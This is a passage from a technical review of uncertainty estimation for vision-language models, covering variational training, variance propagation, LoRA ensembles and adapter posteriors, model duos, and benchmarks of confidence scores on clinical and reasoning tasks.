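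A trained selector did better still. The selector, introduced in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, is a small network on top of a frozen model that learns from labelled examples to predict whether the model's answers are right. With an AdamW-trained BEiT-3 large, it reached an ECE of 0.011 and covered 39.53% of questions at 1% risk, compared with 37.97% for three variational models combined. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model with the selector was also more accurate than the plain AdamW model (79.45% against 78.59%). A selector cannot change a frozen model's answers, so the underlying models must have differed. Even so, the result agrees with the tests on CLIP, where methods trained on labelled errors detected mistakes better than BayesVLM did.

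Wieczorek and colleagues found that, during fine-tuning with either AdamW or IVON, coverage at low risk starts to deteriorate first, then coverage at higher risk, and finally accuracy. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a model may therefore keep one that has already become worse at recognising its mistakes. To avoid this, Wieczorek and colleagues kept the version with the best average coverage at risks from 1% to 5%.

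### Mixing in harder questions

To test the effect of distribution shift, Wieczorek and colleagues replaced some of the VQAv2 questions with questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to make VQA models fail. The images come from the same collection, so mainly the questions change. The mixtures of the two datasets come from *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning From Your Peers* (2023). The table shows coverage at 1% risk for BEiT-3 large.

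| Share of AdVQA questions | AdamW | Variational |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

When two-thirds of the questions come from AdVQA, the variational model answers two and a half times as many as the AdamW model, but it still abstains on more than 93% of questions. As the share of AdVQA questions rises, both models lose about 30 points of coverage, and the gap between them stays at 4 to 5 points. The ratio grows mainly because AdamW's coverage approaches zero, though Wieczorek and colleagues take it as a sign that variational training may be fundamentally more robust.

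The questions the models still answer are mostly easy ones. In the half-and-half mixture, yes-or-no questions make up 31% of the total but nearly three-quarters of those the variational model answers. It answers only 0.2% of the questions that ask for a number, and the AdamW model answers none.

Even these coverages are optimistic, because the calculation uses the test answers to set a new threshold for each mixture. A deployed monitor would keep its old threshold when harder questions arrived, so the error rate among accepted answers would rise above 1% unless the model's confidence fell far enough on those questions.

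### Replacing 64 passes with one

Running a model 64 times per question is too slow for many uses. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), a single pass that carries a mean and a variance for every number inside the network.

In a linear layer, each output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, plus a bias. If all of these are independent, with means μ and variances Σ, the output has

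mean = Σᵢ μ_w,i μ_x,i + μ_b

variance = Σᵢ [(Σ_w,i + μ²_w,i) Σ_x,i + Σ_w,i μ²_x,i] + Σ_b

where w, x and b stand for weights, inputs and bias. The first term in the brackets passes on uncertainty from earlier layers, and the second adds the uncertainty in this layer's own weights.

Nonlinear steps are harder, because uncertainty in the input also changes the average output. A ReLU, for example, outputs 0 for an input of exactly 0. If the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about 0.40. An earlier one-pass method, Streamlining, approximates each such step by a straight line, so it misses this effect. In these tests it did no better at selective prediction than using the mean weights. CVP uses more accurate formulas for activation functions and a new approximation for normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

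CVP still ignores correlations between the numbers inside the network, and it treats attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input influences the others, as certain. To compensate for the accumulated errors from these approximations, it multiplies the variances at several layers by factors fitted on labelled held-out data.

The table compares results for BEiT-3 base on VQAv2. The ensemble and the 64-sample version come from the earlier paper, and their relative time is the number of passes. The 64-sample version subtracts σ from the confidence, while the four-sample version uses the plain average.

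| Method | Relative time | ECE | C@0.5% | C@1% | C@5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, mean weights | 1.0 | 0.038 | 13.8% | 22.1% | 49.4% |
| Variational, 4 samples | 4.0 | 0.022 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 48.7% |
| CVP | 2.3 | 0.032 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble of three | 3.0 | 0.018 | 15.8% | 23.7% | 51.3% |
| Variational, 64 samples | 64.0 | 0.018 | 18.1% | 24.7% | 49.8% |

At 1% risk, CVP covers about as many questions as 64 samples do, with less than a twentieth of the computation. Its calibration is worse, which again shows that ECE is a poor guide to coverage. The ensemble does better than four variational samples on every measure in the table, so ordinary sampling is the weaker option for this model when inference compute is similar. With CVP, the variational model is no longer weaker at low risk, but the ensemble still leads at 5%. The ensemble takes three times as much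 training, while CVP needs only one variational model but roughly twice the memory per pass.

CVP also gave higher coverage than four samples at 1% risk on the other two VQA tests. Coverage rose from 15.7% to 17.4% for ViLT on VQAv2, and from 21.8% to 23.5% for BEiT-3 base on NLVR2. Chance could explain the second difference, given standard errors of about one point.

The fitted factors make it hard to interpret CVP's variances as a faithful calculation from the posterior. At the output layer, the factor for BEiT-3 was above 100 on NLVR2 and below 0.1 on VQAv2, which suggests that the uncorrected variances were far from the values that worked best. The scores are useful for ranking answers, but their size depended heavily on labelled data.

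### A replication with audio, and the step to larger models

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) tested IVON on a newer and larger model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes text, images, audio and video. Chen trained only small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters) and used multiple-choice questions about sounds, such as identifying a marine mammal from its call. With eight samples from the posterior, IVON had an average ECE of 0.100 across three sets of questions, compared with 0.162 for AdamW. On all the questions combined, IVON raised coverage at 1% risk from AdamW's 3.8% to 19.5%, with almost the same accuracy.

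As with BEiT-3 large on VQAv2, the mean weights alone gave most of the gain, reaching 16.6% without sampling. With four samples or fewer, accuracy and coverage could be lower than with the mean weights. Chen did not compare IVON with temperature scaling or an ensemble, so the experiment supports variational training over plain AdamW but doesn't show that it is the best remedy. The low-risk figures also depend on few errors. The test sets have about 2,400 questions in total, so 19.5% coverage at 1% risk allows fewer than five mistakes, although averaging over ten training runs reduces the noise.

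The posterior in this experiment was also far narrower than Bayes' rule would give. Chen set λ to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, as if the model had seen each one more than 1,200 times. Such a high value can stabilise training on small data sets. BayesVLM's tuned τ instead makes the posterior wider than Bayes' rule would give. Both methods improved calibration, but they used posterior widths that were chosen because they worked rather than derived from the amount of data.

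ViLT has 118 million parameters and BEiT-3 base has 228 million, so both are small compared with current generative VLMs. Wieczorek and colleagues chose BEiT-3 partly because it was small enough to fine-tune in full. An ensemble of three such models is practical to train, but separately fine-tuning three copies of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would take much more compute.

The fixed list of answers is a further simplification, because it makes averaging over 64 sets of weights straightforward. With free text, one would first have to match differently worded answers by meaning. Chen's model can generate text, but in this task it only had to output a single token, the letter of the chosen option. Current systems add further steps. In *SIEVES* (2026), for example, a VLM zooms in on parts of an image and reasons about them before answering, and a separate trained selector scores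 the answer together with that visual evidence. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues leave extending CVP to text generation for future work, and Chen does the same for variational training on open-ended answers.

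## Ensembles and posteriors built from a single pretrained model

A deep ensemble of large VLMs would require pretraining every member separately, which few groups can afford. *EMoE* (2025) estimates that training one member of a text-to-image ensemble takes roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000. Practitioners therefore start all members from the same pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning. Sharing this starting point removes much of the disagreement between members that an ensemble is supposed to measure.

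### Why fine-tuned copies agree

Fine-tuning starts at the pretrained weights and usually moves them only a little, so copies trained with different random seeds end up close together. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) describes such copies as settling in the same basin, a region where the loss is low throughout. The model soups technique relies on this to average the weights of several fine-tuned copies into one network, which often predicts about as well as an ensemble of those copies. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch normally produces a useless network.

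Fine-tuned copies of a pretrained model that stay in one loss basin also inherit the same mistakes. Suppose an image encoder gives two species of mushroom nearly the same vector because the captions in its pretraining data mixed them up. Copies fine-tuned on photographs of other mushrooms will all confuse the two species in the same way. Averaging more copies cancels the differences that arose during fine-tuning but does not remove the inherited error.

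*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found an early sign of a problem with such ensembles in reward models, which predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Gleave and Irving copied a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on a random half of a set of human judgements about summaries. The copies' averaged predictions were well calibrated. But when Gleave and Irving used disagreement between the copies to choose which summaries people should judge next, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen summaries.

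To check whether disagreement between ensemble members was itself a poor guide to error, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the judgements and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model, so they could calculate the error on every example. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. They suspected that shared pretraining caused the weak correlation, but they did not test separately pretrained members.

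Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made that comparison with character-level language models of up to 170 million parameters. Two copies shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. The table gives the disagreement between the copies as a percentage of the disagreement between two models trained separately from the start.

| Shared part of training | Remaining disagreement |
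|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |
| 62.5%, then only small adapters trained | 9–18% |

Copies of a model that share a fraction s of their training lose roughly 0.86 × s^0.45 of their disagreement, so copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63%. The formula can't hold over the whole range, because it predicts a loss of 86% for copies that share all their training, which are identical and so must lose 100%.

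These results are discouraging for VLM ensembles whose members share all of their pretraining, but the numbers may not carry over. Fine-tuning uses different data from pretraining, whereas the copies in this study continued training on the same kind of text. Larger models also kept more of their disagreement. With 62.5% of training shared, the remaining disagreement rose from 25% in a model with under 3 million parameters to 38% in the largest. This trend is tentative because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained only one pair per setting.

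### Low-rank adapters

The small adapters in the last row of the table are low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA. They leave a pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted rank-8 adapters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The adapters had about 4.5 million parameters in total.

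A LoRA ensemble stores W₀ once and trains a separate B and A for each member. For the matrix above, ten members add 655,360 weights, while ten full copies would have 168 million.

### Ensembles of adapters

LoRA ensembles can outperform ensembles of fully fine-tuned copies. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) compared the two on vision transformers, with 16 members in each ensemble. Their datasets included HAM10000, a set of photographs of skin lesions.

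| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully fine-tuned network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 84.1% | 0.139 |
| One network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 83.2% | 0.085 |
| 16 fully fine-tuned networks | 79.8% | 0.100 | 85.8% | 0.105 |
| 16 LoRA members | 82.5% | 0.035 | 88.0% | 0.037 |

The LoRA ensemble had about a fourteenth of the parameters of the full ensemble on CIFAR-100 and ran more than five times as fast on single images. Some of its advantage comes from LoRA rather than from ensembling. On CIFAR-100, one LoRA network was better calibrated than 16 together, because averaging made the predictions underconfident, which temperature scaling corrected. On HAM10000, ensembling more than halved the ECE. The HAM10000 accuracies may be too high, because photographs of the same lesion could appear in both the training and test sets.

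These results don't contradict those of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. Both of Mühlematter and colleagues' ensembles started from one pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't measure what is lost by sharing it.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary LoRA ensembles of reward models had too little diversity among their adapters and gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. It adds a training term that pushes the adapters apart. However, when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement among full-parameter copies, disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the ensemble.

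Varying the training procedure looks more promising. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that five output heads with different adapter ranks and dropout rates gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen identical ones. Heads trained on one frozen encoder are expected to converge, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a penalty that prevents this by keeping each head close to its own random starting weights.

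Disagreement among ensemble members depends on training choices, including the learning rate, as well as on what the model has learned. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of agricultural image segmentation, found that LoRA members were less diverse than fully fine-tuned ones at a constant learning rate. With a learning-rate schedule, the LoRA members had higher mutual information, a measure of their disagreement, than the fully fine-tuned ones.

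### Posteriors over adapters

Bayesian LoRA methods train one adapter and estimate a distribution around it. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian to the adapter's weights after training, using a Kronecker approximation like BayesVLM's. BLoB (Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation) learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the adapter's matrix A during training and keeps its other matrix, B, fixed at prediction time. IVON learns means and variances for both matrices.

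*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces training-free Bayesianization (TFB), which adds random noise to A in an adapter that is already trained. TFB searches for the largest noise level σ that changes the loss on a sample of familiar data by no more than a set tolerance, for example 0.3%. It then averages predictions over ten random draws. The user chooses the tolerance, so the width of the posterior depends on tuning, as it does with BayesVLM's τ.

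TFB scales the noise so that its variance is σ² in every direction that B can reach. If a layer receives the vector h, the noise in its output then has variance

σ² × ‖h‖²

in each of r directions, where r is the adapter's rank. This depends on the length of h but not on its direction. BayesVLM's variance, by contrast, grows when an image's features point in directions that were rare in the training data. Transformers usually rescale vectors to similar lengths before these layers, so TFB adds about as much noise for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones. Any extra uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs has to come mainly from the rest of the network responding more strongly to that noise.

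Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to compare these methods, except IVON, with their own method, DALorRA, which learns how often to switch off each of an adapter's eight components. The familiar results below are averages over six question sets, with the model fine-tuned separately on each. For the shifted results, they fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on college chemistry and physics. All figures are percentages.

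| Method | Familiar accuracy | Familiar ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 85.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 | 35.4 |
| LoRA ensemble | 85.8 | 10.2 | 47.0 | 22.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5 | 5.5 | 47.2 | 13.8 |
| BLoB | 84.5 | 4.7 | 45.4 | 13.6 |
| TFB | 84.3 | 4.9 | 44.6 | 15.8 |
| DALorRA | 85.1 | 4.1 | 48.6 | 15.0 |

The ensemble was the most accurate on familiar questions but hardly improved calibration there, probably because all its members were overconfident in the same way. The Bayesian methods cut ECE by more than half on both kinds of question. Their accuracy was similar to plain LoRA's, since the differences on shifted questions were mostly within the noise. BLoB took ten times as long as plain LoRA to predict because it used ten draws.

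DALorRA is about as well calibrated as BLoB, although it adds only 520 parameters and BLoB adds more than 2 million. Evidently, a low ECE doesn't require a detailed posterior over weights.

The Laplace-LoRA figures may be unreliable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Zhang and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA has 91% accuracy, an ECE of 5% and a log loss of 1.04. For all three to be right, the model would have to give the correct answer a probability of around 1 in 20,000 on a typical question it got wrong, so an error in the table seems more likely.

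*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested IVON on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Compared with AdamW, IVON raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 80.7% and lowered the ECE from 18.7% to 10.1%. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA had even lower ECEs (5.4% and 8.2%) but were slightly less accurate than AdamW. As in visual question answering, the mean weights alone gave nearly two-thirds of IVON's calibration gain. Some of that gain came from zeroing the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance, which Cong and colleagues do by default.

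Their results also show that good calibration on unfamiliar questions can be misleading. A simplified Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights raised the ECE on OpenBookQA from 16.3% to 17.1%. Its log loss was too low for an overconfident model with that ECE, so the model had almost certainly become underconfident. On college-level questions, the same approximation had the lowest ECE of all the methods, 8.4% against AdamW's 34.2%. Lower confidence on every question could explain this, as it could part of BayesVLM's gain.

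Neither Cong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included temperature scaling as a comparison or measured how well the uncertainty scores separate unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues did measure error detection on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. The AUROC was 0.82 for BLoB and DALorRA and 0.81 for TFB, but there is no figure for plain LoRA, so it is unclear whether using a posterior improved detection.

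### The missing tests on large VLMs

All of these posterior results come from text-only language models, as do the results for larger models. For example, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that their method reduced ECE by up to 84% in models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. Chen tested IVON with adapters on a model that accepts images, but the model had 3 billion parameters and the questions were about sounds.

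There seems to be no comparable test of an adapter posterior on a VLM with at least 7 billion parameters. The closest is *FUSE*, which uses the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on VQAv2, AdVQA and OKVQA, the last of which requires outside knowledge. However, *FUSE* attaches Gaussian processes to CLIP's image and text encoders and does not estimate a posterior over adapters, so its results can't show whether BLoB or Laplace-LoRA would work on LLaVA.

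### What an adapter posterior leaves out

An adapter posterior covers uncertainty about how to fine-tune one particular pretrained model. A full account would also cover the other models that pretraining could have produced. For a prediction f(x), the law of total variance separates the two:

Var[f(x)] = E[Var(f(x) | W₀)] + Var(E[f(x) | W₀])

The first term is the variance that remains when the pretrained weights W₀ are fixed, averaged over W₀. The second is the variance due to W₀ itself, after averaging over the ways to fine-tune it. An adapter posterior estimates the variance inside the first term for a single W₀ and omits the second term. With enough fine-tuning data, the first term can become very small while the second stays large on inputs the data don't cover.

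Even with W₀ fixed, the posterior covers very few of the possible changes to it. Shi and colleagues prove that TFB's distribution has zero variance, and so no uncertainty about the weights, outside the directions that B can reach. In the 4,096 × 4,096 example with rank 8, B can reach 32,768 of 16.8 million directions, or one in 512. Laplace-LoRA and IVON also vary B, so they can reach more directions, but every change they make still has a rank of at most 8.

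If a VLM's adapters are only in the language model, every draw from the posterior uses the same image encoder. If that encoder fails to register a pedestrian, all the draws may predict that the road is clear. An adapter posterior is better suited to uncertainty that comes from the fine-tuning data, such as when there are too few examples to determine how to label a borderline skin lesion.

### Pairing a large model with a small one

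A second pretrained model brings in some of the missing variation, and it can be much smaller than the first. Zhou and colleagues pair a large image classifier with a small "sidekick" of a different architecture, fine-tune each separately, and add their output scores:

f_duo(x) = w_large × f_large(x) + w_small × f_small(x)

They fit the two weights by minimising log loss on validation data, much as in temperature scaling. If the small model doesn't help, its weight can drop to zero.

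Suppose the large model has a weight of 0.8 and the small model 0.4. The large model scores "cat" 3 points above "dog" on two photographs, so used alone it gives "cat" a probability of 95% on both. The small model scores "cat" 1 point higher on the first photograph and "dog" 2 points higher on the second. The combined lead for "cat" is then 2.8 points on the first and 1.6 on the second, or probabilities of 94% and 83%. The answer is still "cat" for both, but a monitor can now treat the second photograph as riskier.

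Zhou and colleagues tested such duos on five image classification benchmarks with four large models, including a fine-tuned CLIP image encoder. AUROC for detecting errors nearly always improved, even with very small sidekicks. Duos also answered more questions while keeping accuracy at 98%. These gains remained when the large model provided the answers and the duo provided only the uncertainty, so higher accuracy alone did not explain them. ECE barely changed, because temperature scaling had already calibrated the large models.

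The improvements reached 10% to 15% with 10% to 20% more computation, whereas a conventional ensemble of two equal models needs 100% more. Zhou and colleagues appear to measure the improvements as a share of the distance to a perfect score, in which case an AUROC of 0.90 would rise to at most 0.915. The fitted weights are essential because simply averaging the two models' scores made predictions much worse when the sidekick was very small.

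Nobody has shown that duos work as well for generative VLMs. Adding the two models' scores requires both models to score the same list of answers, which is difficult when they divide text into different tokens. A small VLM from the same developer might avoid that problem, but it may repeat the larger model's mistakes if it was trained on the same data or on the larger model's outputs.

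## Benchmarks and stress tests of large generative models

Tests of a posterior or a full ensemble on a large generative VLM are rare. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, call both approaches impractical for VLMs because fine-tuning takes so much computation. Most researchers instead compute scores from one finished model with fixed weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about Bayesian and ensemble methods. The results show how hard it is to detect a large model's errors, and how well a posterior would have to perform to justify the extra computation. The newest model in these tests, Qwen3-VL, dates from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for the stronger models released since.

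### Scores from a single model

The confidence score that takes the least compute uses token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This penalises long answers, because ten tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.60 even though each token is more probable than either token in the short answer. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities. Lower perplexity means higher confidence, and it is 1.18 for the short answer and 1.05 for the long one. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can be used as the score.

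Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. If ten samples contain seven "bag", two "pouch" and one "pocket", agreement is 70% and semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. With seven "bag" and three "pouch", agreement would still be 70%, but semantic entropy would drop to 0.88 bits because the answers are less scattered.

Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is. Some researchers ask for a number. Others show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

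P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities of the two replies. This puts a second question to the same weights, while the other scores describe the distribution of answers to the original question.

### Eight scores on clinical questions

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compares eight uncertainty scores on 12 VLMs. It uses 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight kinds of medical image. The researchers sampled ten answers per question for each of up to four orderings of the options.

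Three of the scores use token probabilities: the average over the response, the lowest token probability, and the probability of the chosen option's letter. Two others use agreement and semantic entropy, which here groups answers by the option chosen. Another computes the entropy of the probabilities the model gives to its sampled responses. The last two use a separate biomedical language model to turn each response into a vector, then measure how far apart the vectors are.

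The table shows eight of the 12 models. The ECE column gives the lowest and highest values among the eight scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, letter probability | AUROC, agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.657 | 19.7–31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.1% | 0.670 | 0.615 | 16.9–32.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.571 | 39.4–43.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.656 | 0.639 | 12.5–28.7 |
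| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.561 | 18.7–53.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.670 | 0.628 | 18.6–48.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 43.9–59.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.549 | 15.0–45.1 |

The best AUROC for any model and score was 0.720, for a model that got more than half the questions wrong. Letter probability was among the best scores for 11 of the 12 models, although it needs only one run. Semantic entropy never differed from agreement by more than 0.4 points of AUROC, as one would expect when both are calculated from counts of the same few options. The two MedGemma models, which Google built for medicine, had some of the least useful scores.

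The ECE figures should be read with caution because most of the scores are not probabilities. Fazla and colleagues converted each score to a confidence by dividing it by a value near its maximum on 1,000 other questions and subtracting the result from 1. A different divisor would give a different ECE. However, GPT-4.1-Mini's ECE was more than 39 points under every score, which is probably not an artefact of this rescaling. For the agreement score, the divisor is at most 1, so rescaling can only lower the confidence, and the model still had an ECE of 42.6 points.

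The scores were generally more useful on models that were more accurate. Across the 12 models, accuracy and the AUROC of letter probability had a correlation of about 0.78. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed the same pattern across kinds of image. It answered 69% of the questions about MRI scans correctly, and its scores were most reliable on those questions. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, where it was right about a third of the time, no score had an AUROC much above 0.60, and the ECE was around 40 points. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 across the eight kinds of image in 74 of the 96 combinations of model and score, but each correlation is rough because it is based on only eight data points.

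Lucky guesses explain part of this. Suppose every question has four options, a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, and a score separates known answers from guesses perfectly. The score's AUROC is 0.93 if the model is right 69% of the time, but only 0.66 if it is right 33% of the time, because two-thirds of its right answers are then lucky. A low AUROC on hard multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that a score fails to detect guessing. But a score that detected guessing would also be low on the hard questions, and an ECE of around 40 points suggests that these scores were not.

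### Removing the right answer

Fazla and colleagues then made two modified versions of the questions. In one, they added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. In the other, they replaced the right answer with this option, making it the correct choice. A useful uncertainty score should rise as accuracy falls.

The table shows the effect on accuracy and on average uncertainty, measured by disagreement among sampled answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

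| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, "none" added | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Uncertainty, "none" added | Uncertainty, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 40.2% | 31.4% | +18.3 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 36.5% | 30.7% | +22.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 40.7% | 9.5% | +4.0 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 36.5% | 13.0% | +9.5 | −1.4 |
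| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 35.6% | 6.4% | +4.1 | +0.9 |

Replacing the right answer reduced accuracy by 12 to 33 points across the 12 models, but uncertainty barely changed for most of them. Uncertainty rose more when the right answer was still available, probably because that version has one more option. A monitor that used this uncertainty score would raise more alarms on the version where the model makes fewer mistakes.

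Replacing the right answer also worsened ranking. The AUROC of letter probability fell to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and below 0.5 for eight of the 12 models. For those eight, the few right answers tended to look more uncertain than the wrong ones, apparently because the models were less confident when they chose "none" than when they chose a wrong diagnosis.

The test is artificial, and models' reluctance to choose "none" may come partly from exam-style training data, in which that option is seldom right. But clinicians do ask questions based on a mistaken list of possibilities, and a model that then picks the least bad option with full confidence is dangerous.

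More encouragingly, Fazla and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty on the original questions helped predict which of its correct answers would turn wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, letter probability predicted this with an AUROC of 0.798 when they added "none" and 0.648 when they replaced the right answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.773 and 0.626. A plausible reason is that a model that truly recognises a condition is more likely to notice when that condition is missing from the list.

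The abstract calls this signal reliable, which overstates how well it works on the harder version. About 60% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's right answers failed there, and with an AUROC of 0.648, the signal did not separate many of them from the answers that held up. It worked better for some models, with an AUROC of 0.770 for Molmo-72B, but for MedGemma-27B several scores tended to rate the answers that failed as safer than those that held up. Fazla and colleagues conclude that the signal is not strong or consistent enough to predict individual failures.

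### Written-out reasoning inflates confidence

The models in the clinical test gave short answers, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that this reasoning can make token probabilities nearly useless for detecting errors, even when it makes the answers more accurate.

They tested four open VLMs with and without a prompt to think step by step, along with a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason without being asked. Their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how fast the error rate falls as one discards the most uncertain answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B on four data sets: mathematical problems with figures (MathVista), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision), questions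 that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA), and cat and dog breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet).

| Data set | Token probability, no reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason | Agreement, no reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
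| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% without reasoning to 80% for the model trained to reason, but the PRR of token probability fell almost to zero, meaning that token probabilities barely helped to identify the model's remaining mistakes.

By the time the model writes its final answer, the reasoning has usually settled what the answer will be. One of Welch and colleagues' examples is a measurement question to which the right answer is 2 inches. The model's reasoning drifts towards 3 inches, and the probability of "3" climbs as it does so. The final token probability then mostly measures whether the answer matches the reasoning, which it nearly always does. In symbols,

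p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over everything the model might have written. The token probability of one response gives only the last factor. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason their way to 2 inches and half to 3 inches, and each attempt then gives its own conclusion a probability of 99%. Token probability reports 99% every time, while agreement among many attempts is about 50%.

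Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer while reasoning. They blanked out every mention and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning did not cause the low PRR.

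Agreement held up much better, and Welch and colleagues recommend it for models that reason. Their full results support this for answering questions but not for recognising breeds. With all four models, prompted reasoning improved agreement's PRR on the three question-answering data sets and reduced it on Oxford-IIIT Pet. For breeds, each model's best ranking came from answering directly and using either token probabilities or stated confidence as the score. Reasoning in words probably adds little when the difficulty is seeing the difference between two similar dogs.

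Prompted reasoning similarly improved calibration, lowering the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and data set, but the ECE often remained high. Even the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason had an ECE of 28 points on MMMU-Pro-Vision, compared with 8 on MathVista. Measuring agreement also took a lot of compute, since Welch and colleagues sampled ten complete chains of reasoning per question.

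Asking the model whether its answer was right gave mixed results. On MathVista, the PRR of the resulting score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 with prompted reasoning but was only 0.291 for the model trained to reason.

### Sharp images that mislead

Sampling more answers cannot reveal an error if every sample starts from the same misreading of the image. Suppose a photograph shows a bag that looks like a pouch, and the image encoder produces features typical of pouches. The language model will then answer "pouch" ten times out of ten, and semantic entropy will be zero even though the answer is wrong.

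In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in questions from VILP that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. The images in VILP contradict the answer suggested by the question's wording. To measure the model's visual uncertainty, they converted its internal representation of each image patch into probabilities over words and calculated their entropy. When this entropy was low, semantic entropy was also low, even though all the answers were wrong. Adding slight noise to the images made the answers more varied.

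Their method, visual semantic entropy (VSE), builds on this. It makes ten copies of the image with different random noise, samples one answer for each, and groups the answers by meaning. The score is

Σ wₖ wⱼ d(k, j), summed over all pairs of different groups

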